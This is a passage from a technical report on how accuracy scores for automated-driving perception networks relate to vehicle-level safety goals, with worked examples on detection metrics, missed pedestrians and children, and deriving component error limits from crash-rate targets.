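More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the dashboard light would come on with braking in that data too. The National Academies committee recommends tools that show which parts of an image led to an output, and tests that alter irrelevant details such as the background. These tests are partial specifications, because they require the output to stay the same when, for example, the dashboard light is switched on or off. But engineers can only write such a requirement for a shortcut they have thought of.

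### End-to-end networks and foundation models

Salay and Czarnecki assumed that each network has a defined task within a conventional design, and they excluded end-to-end driving from their analysis. If an end-to-end network outputs only a planned path or driving commands, and not the distance to the vehicle ahead, engineers have no distance estimate to apply a tolerance to. Some designs also output detected objects, but the planned path does not necessarily depend on them. The training data are often recordings of human driving, so the label shows what the driver did but not why.

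Shortcuts are a particular risk here. *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts how a simple planner with no view of the road achieved competitive benchmark scores using only the car's own motion, its recent path and the navigation command. At least one newer benchmark removes the near-trivial scenes, and its creators report that a planner using only the car's own motion no longer keeps up with planners that use sensors. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence about these systems still consists mostly of benchmark results.

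Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, also bring language into the system. A vision-language-action model can take camera images and a passenger's instructions and produce driving actions. Researchers have begun to state requirements for the whole vehicle for such systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard analysis of SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator. The analysis combines SimLingo's functions with nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, to identify what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. The main requirements are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones.

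Unlike most test sets, these requirements are derived from hazards. But "dangerous instruction" is a human category, like "pedestrian", and the same analysis includes the function of processing camera information "properly", which no test can check until someone defines "properly". *UniSTPA* (2025) also starts from unsafe actions of the whole system, but extends the analysis to training. One of the causes of danger it identifies is a training process that rewards fast cruising at the expense of safe merging. A developer can address this cause without defining anything in terms of pixels.

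Partial specifications are possible at this level too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) adds a pedestrian to a real driving scene, or changes only the lighting, and measures how the planned path changes. The plan should become more cautious when a pedestrian is added and stay the same when only the lighting changes.

Another approach is to restore explicit interfaces between components. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that safety requirements concern objects, distances and time, not pixels. They want foundation models to produce an explicit description of the scene, with units, uncertainties and a way to report "unknown", and conventional software to make decisions from that description. Each component would have a contract stating its assumptions and what it must deliver. Engineers would then use formal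 proofs only for the parts they can specify.

Smaller systems already use contracts of this kind. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract as a set of possible estimates that includes the network's actual outputs, at least in some conditions. If the controller is safe for every estimate in the set, engineers can prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead starts from the safety property and calculates which perception errors the rest of the system can tolerate.

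Engineers can write a contract for what the network must achieve without defining a pedestrian. They still have to show that the network meets the contract on real images, and for that they again depend on a finite set of labelled examples. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between sensor data and the objects in such a description is often incomplete in open environments.

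## What accuracy scores measure and what a safety goal asks

Engineers score a network by comparing its outputs with the labels on a set of examples. Researchers designed the usual scores to rank detectors against each other. A safety goal limits the rate of dangerous events, and engineers need further information about the car and the road to convert a score into such a rate.

### How the scores are calculated

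An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A box almost never matches a label to the pixel, so the scoring program measures how well the two coincide. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose the label around a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box has the same size but lies 10 pixels to the right. The overlap is 4,000 pixels and the union is 6,000, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the box counts as a true positive. If the box lies 20 pixels to the right, the IoU is 3,000/7,000, or 0.43. The program then records a false positive (a box without a matching object) and a false negative (an object without a matching box), even though the detector clearly responded to the pedestrian.

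The survey *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) gives the two basic ratios:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall.

Both ratios depend on the confidence threshold below which the program discards boxes. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe the standard way around this, which is to vary the threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. This area is the average precision (AP). Here is a small example with four real pedestrians and five boxes:

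| Threshold | Box added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The program usually smooths the curve first, by giving each recall the highest precision found at that recall or higher. The smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 beyond that, because the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. The AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

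Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP across all classes. If the same detector has an AP of 0.91 for vehicles, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80. The program often also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023).

For driving, a common alternative is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, introduced with a dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. Here the detector places three-dimensional boxes on a map of the surroundings. A box matches an object if their centres are close enough on the ground, and the AP is an average over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues chose distance because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small position error reduces the IoU to zero. The score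 is

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error)) over five errors]

The five errors cover position (in metres), size, orientation (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attributes such as sitting or standing. PointPillars, a lidar detector, had an mAP of 0.305 and errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37, so its NDS was (1.525 + 3.00)/10, or 0.45. MonoDIS, a camera detector, had almost the same mAP, 0.304, but its NDS was 0.38, mostly because its velocity error was 1.55 metres per second. The formula caps each error at 1, so a velocity error of 15 metres per second would have given the same score.

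### Units

A recall of 97 percent means that the detector missed 3 of every 100 labelled objects, where the same vehicle counts again in every labelled image. The nuScenes annotators labelled two images per second, so a vehicle in view for ten seconds counts as 20 objects. A safety goal instead limits failures, usually per hour or per encounter (safety engineers say "per demand"). To convert between the two, engineers need to know how many encounters occur per hour and whether misses cluster in time, because a miss seldom matters unless it continues over many consecutive images.

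False alarms have the same problem. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard score for pedestrian detectors, the log-average miss rate. This score averages the miss rate over nine detector settings, ranging from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. At ten images per second, that is 360 to 36,000 false detections per hour. Most of these would lie outside the car's path or vanish in the next image, but the score doesn't measure how many would make the car brake.

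### Which objects matter

A test set might contain 900 distant parked cars and 100 pedestrians close to the vehicle. If detector A misses 30 of the parked cars and detector B misses 30 of the pedestrians, both have a recall of 97 percent. Their precision is also the same if they raise equally many false alarms. The misses would barely affect how a car with detector A drives, but a car with detector B would fail to detect 30 percent of the pedestrians close to it.

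In this example, mAP would show the difference because it gives pedestrians and cars equal weight, however many there are of each. It would not show the difference if detector B missed nearby pedestrians and detector A missed the same number of distant ones.

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) ran this comparison on real driving scenes from nuScenes. They deleted five vehicles from the correct labels for each scene. The NDS was about the same whether the deleted vehicles were distant or near, and whether they were slow or fast.

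The mix of objects in the data makes this worse. Pedestrian-detection researchers usually report results on the "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons dataset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 percent visible. Feifel and colleagues calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs about 22 metres for an emergency stop, including processing time and a margin, and that a person at this distance appears about 190 pixels tall in the image. Of the clearly visible pedestrians in the validation data, 348 were at least that tall and 1,269 were smaller. In one image, the subset's rules excluded a person standing directly in front of the car.

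The team trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four designs. The designs ranked in much the same order on the standard score as on distant pedestrians, but in a different order on near pedestrians. For near pedestrians, the researchers compared misses at equal numbers of "ghost" detections, which are boxes with no pedestrian anywhere near them. The design that came second on the standard score came last on this measure. The design with the worst standard score came second, and was statistically hard to separate from the best.

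According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the official nuScenes scoring leaves out labelled objects with no lidar or radar return. This exclusion is fair when comparing algorithms that depend on those sensors, but a car can still hit a pedestrian its sensors did not detect.

### Averages and weak subgroups

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled pedestrians in four driving datasets as adults or children and ran eight detectors on them. Faster R-CNN, a widely used general-purpose detector, missed 5.24 percent of the adults and 26.06 percent of the children. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians were children, so the detector's overall miss rate was 5.9 percent. If it had missed every child, its overall miss rate would still have been 8 percent, which is a recall of 92 percent.

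All eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults, by 20 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because children are smaller in the image. At night, Faster R-CNN missed 34 percent of children, but this figure is based on only about 70 children.

Poor detection in other subgroups matters because of what the people in them are doing. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,909 pedestrians by posture and direction, and found that detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road.

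Averaging over classes can also hide a weakness. PointPillars and MonoDIS have nearly identical mAPs, but PointPillars has an AP of 68 percent for cars and 1.1 percent for bicycles, while MonoDIS has 48 percent for cars and 24.5 percent for bicycles. PointPillars has the higher NDS, although it is nearly useless for detecting bicycles.

### Matching tolerances and stopping distance

At the loosest nuScenes tolerance, a predicted box 4 metres from the true position still counts as a match. This error is harmless for a vehicle 70 metres away. But if a car needs 26 metres to stop and a stationary vehicle is 26 metres ahead, an estimate of 30 metres may make the car brake 4 metres too late. An estimate of 22 metres would make it brake early, but both errors affect the score equally. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two predicted boxes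 for a truck ahead. Both have the same IoU and position error, but one leaves the near end of the truck uncovered, so a planner could treat occupied road as free.

A fixed tolerance can also be too strict. A project at Carnegie Mellon University found that camera detectors scored worse between 50 and 80 metres than their plotted outputs would suggest, and proposed tolerances that grow with distance. The choice of rule can change how detectors rank. In the comparison by Caesar and colleagues, switching from IoU to a 2-metre tolerance put MonoDIS ahead of both lidar detectors for detecting bicycles, although the detectors' outputs were the same.

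### Misses and false alarms

Safety analysis sets separate limits for misses and false alarms. Scores such as average precision (AP) combine the two and average over many confidence thresholds, but a car runs its detector at one threshold. Philion and colleagues also point out that a false positive right in front of the car lowers a detector's mean AP (mAP) about as much as one 30 metres behind it.

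For each of their detectors, Feifel and colleagues found the setting that missed the fewest near pedestrians and counted the ghost detections at that setting. The lowest count was 0.48 per image, or about 17,000 per hour at ten images per second. Software that follows objects from one image to the next would remove many of these, so the figure is not a rate of needless braking, but it does show that a very low miss rate can come with many ghost detections. The researchers also found that the log-average miss rate was unrelated to the number of ghost detections at this setting.

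The F1 score, another common way to combine precision and recall, has the same weakness. *EPSM* (2025) describes a scene in which a car approaches a junction and its detector never finds the one vehicle on a collision course. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, because the detector finds most of the other objects.

### Frequencies in the test and on the road

An average score over a test set depends on the conditions its creators chose to include. Caesar and colleagues selected 15 hours of driving from a larger collection, then picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds each by hand, including some with jaywalkers, construction sites and ambulances. This is a sensible way to build a demanding test, and a detector may well do better in ordinary traffic. In the finished dataset, 11.6 percent of the labelled frames are from night-time and 19.4 percent from rain, but these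 shares do not represent any particular car's operational design domain. BMW's traffic-jam system, for example, drives only on motorways and never in rain.

The mix of conditions can change a score considerably. ALFNet, one of the pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested, missed 27 percent of adults by day and 65 percent by night. If 11.6 percent of the adults were seen at night, it would miss 31 percent overall, and if half were, it would miss 46 percent. Engineers can correct for this when they know the miss rate in each condition and how common each condition is on the road, but a single published score includes neither.

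### 97 percent and one in a billion

In an often-quoted remark, George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said that machine-learning researchers "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent", whereas a safety-critical system should have errors of 10⁻⁹ (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Dividing a 3 percent error rate by 10⁻⁹ seems to show that networks are 30 million times too unreliable.

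The comparison is right about the difference in ambition between the two fields. Thomas Dietterich, another committee member, adds that machine-learning researchers usually look at average accuracy and safety engineers at the worst case. But Pappas gave no unit for 10⁻⁹. Frueh explains it as a share of time without error, while in the BMW example it is a number of deaths per hour. The 97 percent is typically a share of pictures. The size of the gap depends on how engineers connect the two, as three calculations for a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour show:

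| Assumption | Permitted error of one network | Excess at a 3 percent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong image is fatal, at 36,000 images per hour | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image | about a trillion times |
| One stopped vehicle every 50 hours, one collision in ten fatal, a single network | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter | 60,000 times |
| The same vehicle, with three networks that vote and miss independently | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter | about 70 times |

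In the last row, the car fails to stop only if at least two of the three networks miss the vehicle. If each misses it independently with probability p, the probability of this is about 3p², and setting that equal to 5 × 10⁻⁷ gives p = 4 × 10⁻⁴. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since fog or an odd-looking trailer could make several sensors miss the vehicle at once. The last two rows also treat the 3 percent as a miss rate per encounter, which cannot be determined from a score per image.

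Pappas's conclusion holds in all three calculations, because 3 percent is too high in every row. His proposed remedy, surrounding the network with safeguards, is also the difference between the second row and the third. The figure of 30 million, however, is not a measurement. Comparing the two numbers requires first specifying the unit, the exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and what the rest of the system does when the network is wrong.

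### A medical example

The rest of the system can also cancel the benefit of a good component. A common metric in medicine, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* warns that AUROC shows how well a model separates the two groups, but not whether patients do better when doctors act on its output.

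A British trial, LungIMPACT, tested this for lung cancer. Software that marks abnormal chest X-rays had performed well in studies of past images, according to Oncology News' *AI triage shows no impact on lung cancer diagnostic timelines*. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues describe how they randomised X-rays requested by family doctors. In one group, the software moved suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five hospital trusts, and 558 patients turned out to have lung cancer.

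University Hospitals Birmingham, one of the participating trusts, reports that the median wait for a radiologist to read the X-ray fell from 47 to 34 hours. But Patient Safety Learning notes that the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the software and 46 days without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis and time to treatment were also similar.

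Much of the explanation is that the software saved only 13 hours of a process that takes about 1,100. Even if every hour had carried through, patients would have had their diagnosis only half a day earlier. UCLH (2026), the trust that led the trial, points out that the hospitals had not changed anything after the X-ray was read, and patients still waited for scans and appointments. The software may also be partly responsible, because its findings often disagreed with the radiologists' reports, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026). The result does not rule out a benefit in a hospital where reading X-rays is the main delay. An AUROC could not have settled any of this, because it does not measure how long patients wait for a CT scan.

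### When average accuracy is informative

Many engineers would reply that a high score is at least necessary for safety, because a detector with a poor score is unlikely to be safe. An entry, not vetted by the OECD, in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* goes further, stating that NDS "directly supports 'Safety'" by measuring how well a system detects objects.

High overall accuracy is not strictly necessary for safety. Detector A could miss all 900 distant parked cars, reducing its recall to 10 percent, and still find every pedestrian near the car. But in practice, detectors seldom fail so selectively. Among the eight that Li and colleagues tested, the four that missed the fewest adults also missed the fewest children. *EPSM* acknowledges that performance and safety correlate strongly in most scenes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*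 (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 16 detectors tested in a simulator, those with better average scores tended to have fewer collisions.

The reply holds best when errors are spread over all kinds of objects. When Philion and colleagues deleted labels at random, both the NDS and a score based on how the car's planned path changed fell. The two scores diverged only when the researchers chose which vehicles to delete. A large difference in average accuracy is therefore a good reason to prefer one detector to another for the same car, but a difference of a percentage point or two is a weak reason, as the reversed rankings for near pedestrians show.

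An average can also give a guarantee about a subgroup, but only if it is high enough. A detector cannot miss more children than it misses pedestrians in total, so

miss rate in a subgroup ≤ overall miss rate / the subgroup's share of the test set

Detectors A and B have an overall miss rate of 3 percent, and near pedestrians make up 10 percent of the objects, so the highest possible miss rate for near pedestrians is 30 percent, which is detector B's actual rate. Children made up 2.9 percent of the pedestrians in the four driving datasets, so a detector with an overall miss rate of 5.9 percent could miss every child. The overall miss rate would have to be below 0.3 percent to guarantee, without other data on the detector's performance, that it misses no more than one in ten of those children.

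## Deriving component error limits from a crash-rate target

To convert errors per image into crashes per hour, engineers have to work out which sequences of errors would make the car crash and how often those sequences occur. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does this with a chain of probabilities that runs from the crash rate of the whole car down to the error rate on single images. Earlier safety arguments for automated cars left these steps out. For example, one published template has a limit on crashes per million miles at the top and a claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images at the bottom, with no explanation of how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

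Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk limit down into limits for each component but is vague about how to do it, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done it.

### From a crash rate to single frames

A misperception is any output that differs from the true state of the scene. Most misperceptions are harmless, so Salay and colleagues look for hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of misperceptions that leads to a dangerous action. For example, if the car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic and the detector misses an approaching vehicle for long enough, the car will pull out in front of it. The same misses would do no harm if the car were waiting at a red light.

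Engineers derive the list of patterns from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. They define the patterns so that no crash belongs to two of them, and add a residual for crashes that fit none:

crash rate from misperceptions ≤ sum of the crash rates of all listed patterns + residual

The crash rate of each pattern is a product of three numbers:

exposure × P(misperceptions | situation) × P(crash | situation and misperceptions)

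Exposure depends on the roads and usually not on the detector. Engineers who don't know the probability that a dangerous sequence ends in a crash can set it to 1, which can only overstate the risk. The probability that a dangerous sequence occurs depends on the detector and is hard to measure directly, because a reasonably good detector seldom produces a whole sequence.

Engineers break down the probability of the dangerous sequence in a given situation by conditions that make perception harder without changing how the car drives, such as rain, poor light or an unusually shaped vehicle. For each condition, they estimate how common it is in that situation and how likely the sequence is under it, multiply the two, and add up the products. One more condition, called nominal, covers everything else.

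The last step goes from sequences to single frames. A frame is one camera image or lidar scan together with the detector's output. Engineers measure how often the detector makes the relevant error in a frame, ignoring all other errors, and calculate the probability of the whole sequence from that rate.

Engineers can start with measured error rates, calculate an upper bound on the crash rate, and see which dangerous situation contributes most to it. They can also work backwards, treating the permitted crash rate as a risk budget, giving each situation a share, and calculating the error rate the detector must achieve. Krook and colleagues divided such a budget among sensing, planner and brakes, and here engineers further divide the sensing share among the situations. To limit minor and fatal crashes separately, they keep a budget for each.

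### The stopped-car case

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full, the failure to brake for a stopped car. Their automated car drives at up to 40 km/h in a small German city, in daylight and clear summer weather. Its detector, PointPillars, processes ten lidar frames per second and sends its output to a tracker. The tracker stores objects from earlier frames and predicts their next positions, so a single missed detection does not remove a car from the planner's input.

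The number of misses that makes a crash possible depends on the tracker and the brakes:

- The tracker drops a car after 9 consecutive missed frames.
- The planner then stops braking and may even accelerate. Using physics and simulation, the team found that in the worst case, 20 metres from the stopped car, an interruption of 0.48 seconds makes the crash unavoidable. That is 5 more frames.
- A crash therefore needs at least 14 missed frames.
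- Comfortable braking from 40 km/h takes about 5.5 seconds, so the detector has up to 55 frames in which to miss the car.

The pattern is therefore at least 14 misses in up to 55 frames, whether or not they are consecutive. This definition is deliberately broad, so it includes some sequences that the tracker would handle, such as two separate runs of nine misses.

To estimate exposure, the team assumes that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every junction and that junctions are 500 metres apart. At 40 km/h the vehicle travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the fraction of frames that end an approach to a stopped car is 1.11/500, or 0.0022.

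The miss rates come from KITTI dataset frames that have a vehicle ahead. The team separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from normal ones, and counted the frames in which PointPillars missed the vehicle ahead. (The metric as printed counts the frames without this error, but the paper's tables use the share of frames with it.) To allow for the limited samples, the calculation uses an upper 99 percent confidence bound instead of the measured rate.

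If misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of the pattern follows from the binomial formula, where p is the miss rate per frame and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55:

P(at least 14 misses) = sum from k = 14 to 55 of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
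| 99 percent bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of scenes (upper bound) | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Product of the last two rows | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two products add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. The team sets the probability of a crash after 14 misses to 1, so the bound for this pattern is 0.0022 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame-time (a tenth of a second). The residual remains unspecified because the example covers only one pattern.

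Crowded scenes account for 89 percent of the bound, although the detector did slightly better in them, contrary to the team's expectations. The team had only 67 crowded frames, and PointPillars missed the vehicle in 3 of them. A sample this small leaves a wide margin of error, which the binomial formula magnifies. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the bound for the whole pattern would be about nine times lower. More data would therefore strengthen this car's safety argument even without a change to the network.

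### When a detector keeps missing the same car

Salay and colleagues do not convert their result to hours. The figures in this paragraph and the following table are further calculations from their numbers. An hour has 36,000 frames, so 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame-time is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours, with about 80 stops an hour. This upper bound rests on several pessimistic choices. If the measured miss rates replace the 99 percent bounds, the same formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour.

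However, one choice is optimistic, and it matters more than all the others. The binomial formula treats each frame as an independent chance to detect the car. If the detector instead misses a given car either in every frame or in none, the probability of 14 misses equals the miss rate, about 7 percent, and the crash rate is 5.6 per hour. The table compares these cases and gives the miss rate that would meet an illustrative target of 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour.

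| How misses of the same car are related | Crashes per hour, using the 99 percent bounds | Miss rate allowed for 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 0.008 | about 3 percent |
| One car in 1,000 never detected, other misses independent | 0.09 | none, as the undetected cars alone cause 0.08 |
| Each car missed in every frame or in none | 5.6 | about one in a billion |

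Systems with the same score per frame can therefore have crash rates that differ by a factor of 700, and the allowed miss rates differ by a factor of about 25 million. The case in the middle row is perhaps the most worrying because it would be so hard to notice. If one car in a thousand is undetectable, the miss rate per frame rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the sampling error in the KITTI figures, but the crash rate becomes about eleven times as high.

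Correlation between misses also changes how much a lower miss rate helps. Halving the 6.7 percent miss rate in normal scenes makes the pattern about 4,000 times rarer there if misses are independent, but only half as common if they are fully correlated. A team that assumes independence may work on reducing the average miss rate when it should be looking for the few vehicles its detector always misses.

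Salay and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not always independent. They consider independence a suitable assumption for typical cars, but they expect that a detector will probably keep missing an unusual car it has missed once, and they want separate formulas for the two groups. Independence also depends on the cause of the error. In their left-turn example, rain may disturb the measured position of an oncoming car differently in each frame, whereas a highly reflective surface disturbs it in every frame.

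Both kinds of miss occur in practice. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines objects that a detector finds in one frame, misses in the next and finds again in the one after. A tracker bridges such gaps easily. But *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that standard trackers assume independent detections, while real detections at nearby moments are "highly correlated". The stopped-car bound is so low because it also assumes independence, which tracking researchers had already called unrealistic.

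Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid the assumption altogether. They use only the fact that a car cannot miss an obstacle in all frames more often than it misses it in any one of them:

P(no braking) ≤ the smallest miss probability among the individual frames

The derivation does not assume that repeated looks at an obstacle make detection more reliable than the best single look. For example, if the road has less than one obstacle per 100 km and the detector fails at the most favourable distance less than once in 1,000 approaches, the car has less than one collision per 100,000 km. The derivation assumes independence between looks only to prove a car unsafe. If the collision rate is too high even under that favourable assumption, no argument about correlation can make the design acceptable.

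The worst-case bound is sound, but it requires very high accuracy on each frame. For the stopped-car pattern it would again give 5.6 crashes per hour, which assumes that a tracker with 55 frames to work with achieves nothing. Few engineers would believe that. To get a better estimate, they need to measure how long misses last on complete approaches to many different cars, and a test set of separate images does not contain this information.

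Misses can also coincide between sensors. Werling and colleagues illustrate their two-out-of-three vote with sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Assuming independence, and allowing for the small sample, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Engineers who tested only the whole system would need around 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so assuming independence cuts the testing by 99 percent. But if the one pedestrian that the second sensor missed was also one of the two that the third missed, the car would have failed once in those 1,000 encounters, about 90 times as often as predicted. Engineers can at least check for such overlaps if they record all three sensors together.

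### Other ways to derive a requirement

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses a much shorter chain. It multiplies the rate of severe perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a crash. The paper estimates this share at 19.9 percent from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Most of that time is spent closing in on a slower vehicle. Human drivers on these motorways have a severe accident about once every 130,000 hours. If an automated car is to have no more than one per million hours, its perception system can make at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe errors per hour.

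Oboril and colleagues then tested PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings and found 3 severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate error, which gave 12 errors per hour and an estimated crash every 0.4 hours. Counting 3 errors instead would have given a crash every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their model treats one miss of 500 frames like 100 misses of 5 frames, and they planned to add the duration of errors later.

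PointPillars is also the detector in the stopped-car case, where the bound was 0.008 crashes per hour, about 300 times lower. The roads, speeds and data differ, so the bounds are not a fair comparison of the two methods. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about the rest of the car. Oboril and colleagues assume that any severe miss in a dangerous situation can cause a crash, while Salay and colleagues assume that the car has a tracker and that a crash requires 14 misses.

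*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed model, which follows the car through time. It divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at a junction, whether it is moving fast, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. It estimates from recorded traffic how often cars move between these states. In each hazardous state, the perception system may detect the hazard at once, detect it late or miss it. The model is meant to let designers allocate permitted failure probabilities to perception and to the driving policy, which determines how the car responds.

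In one set of calculations, perception misses one hazard in 1,000, and the probability of a serious accident in a year of non-stop driving is about 0.1 percent. In another, perception is perfect but the driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵, and the probability is 1.2 percent. Popov and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the driving policy dominates. However, these calculations assume that the vehicle always detects a missed hazard after a short delay and never crashes before then, so they exclude cases such as a stopped car that the detector never finds. The result supports putting effort into the driving policy, but not relaxing the limits on persistent misses.

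More usefully, they recommend improving detection first in fast driving between junctions, where a given failure probability causes the most serious accidents. For parameters that nobody can measure well, they try a range of values to find where the accident rate becomes unacceptable. They say that how to estimate the parameters reliably is still an open question.

Engineers can also derive requirements without calculating a crash rate. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start with a requirement on the car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They turn it into three requirements on the detector:

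- It must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. The paper gives this as the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h on a damp road. At the deceleration it assumes, braking alone takes only about 25 metres, which leaves 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and react.
- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one of five frames. The computer may be too slow to find everything in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.
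- It must place the pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position, which the team judged to be a sufficient safety margin.

The position requirement leads to requirements on the labels. If an annotator draws a box that leaves out a pedestrian's arm, the detector could appear to meet the 50 cm limit when it does not. Each box must therefore contain the whole person and be at most 10 percent larger than necessary.

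The one-in-five rule has an advantage over an average miss rate because it applies to sequences. A detector that met it on every approach would miss a stopped car in at most 11 of 55 frames, which is below the 14 that Salay and colleagues consider dangerous, and this limit does not depend on misses being independent. But the rule allows no exceptions, and no detector will meet it on every approach. Gauerhof and colleagues do not derive how often a detector may break it. Salay and colleagues find the example compelling but note that it offers no general method for deriving component requirements from vehicle requirements.

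The experiment also shows how difficult such requirements are to test. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians filmed from cars. Its log-average miss rate was 29 percent overall and 47 percent for pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall. They could not check the one-in-five rule because they had no software to evaluate detections across frames. Most pedestrians in the dataset were also much closer than 50 metres, so the dataset was unsuitable for testing detection at the distance where the car has to decide.

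Some of the same researchers later wrote a general procedure, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Engineers first allocate a safety requirement to the component in ordinary terms, then translate it into something a machine-learning team can measure. They have to consider the rest of the system. For example, the requirement on a network can be looser if there is a conventional backup sensor, and the acceptable error rates for cancer-screening software depend on whether a clinician checks its output independently. The procedure takes the acceptable level of risk as an input rather than deriving it.

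### Where the top number comes from

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the principles behind acceptable risk under ISO 21448. One requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Another requires developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The first can yield a number, such as the accident rate of human drivers. The second depends on cost and judgement, so two companies could apply it honestly and arrive at different risk budgets.

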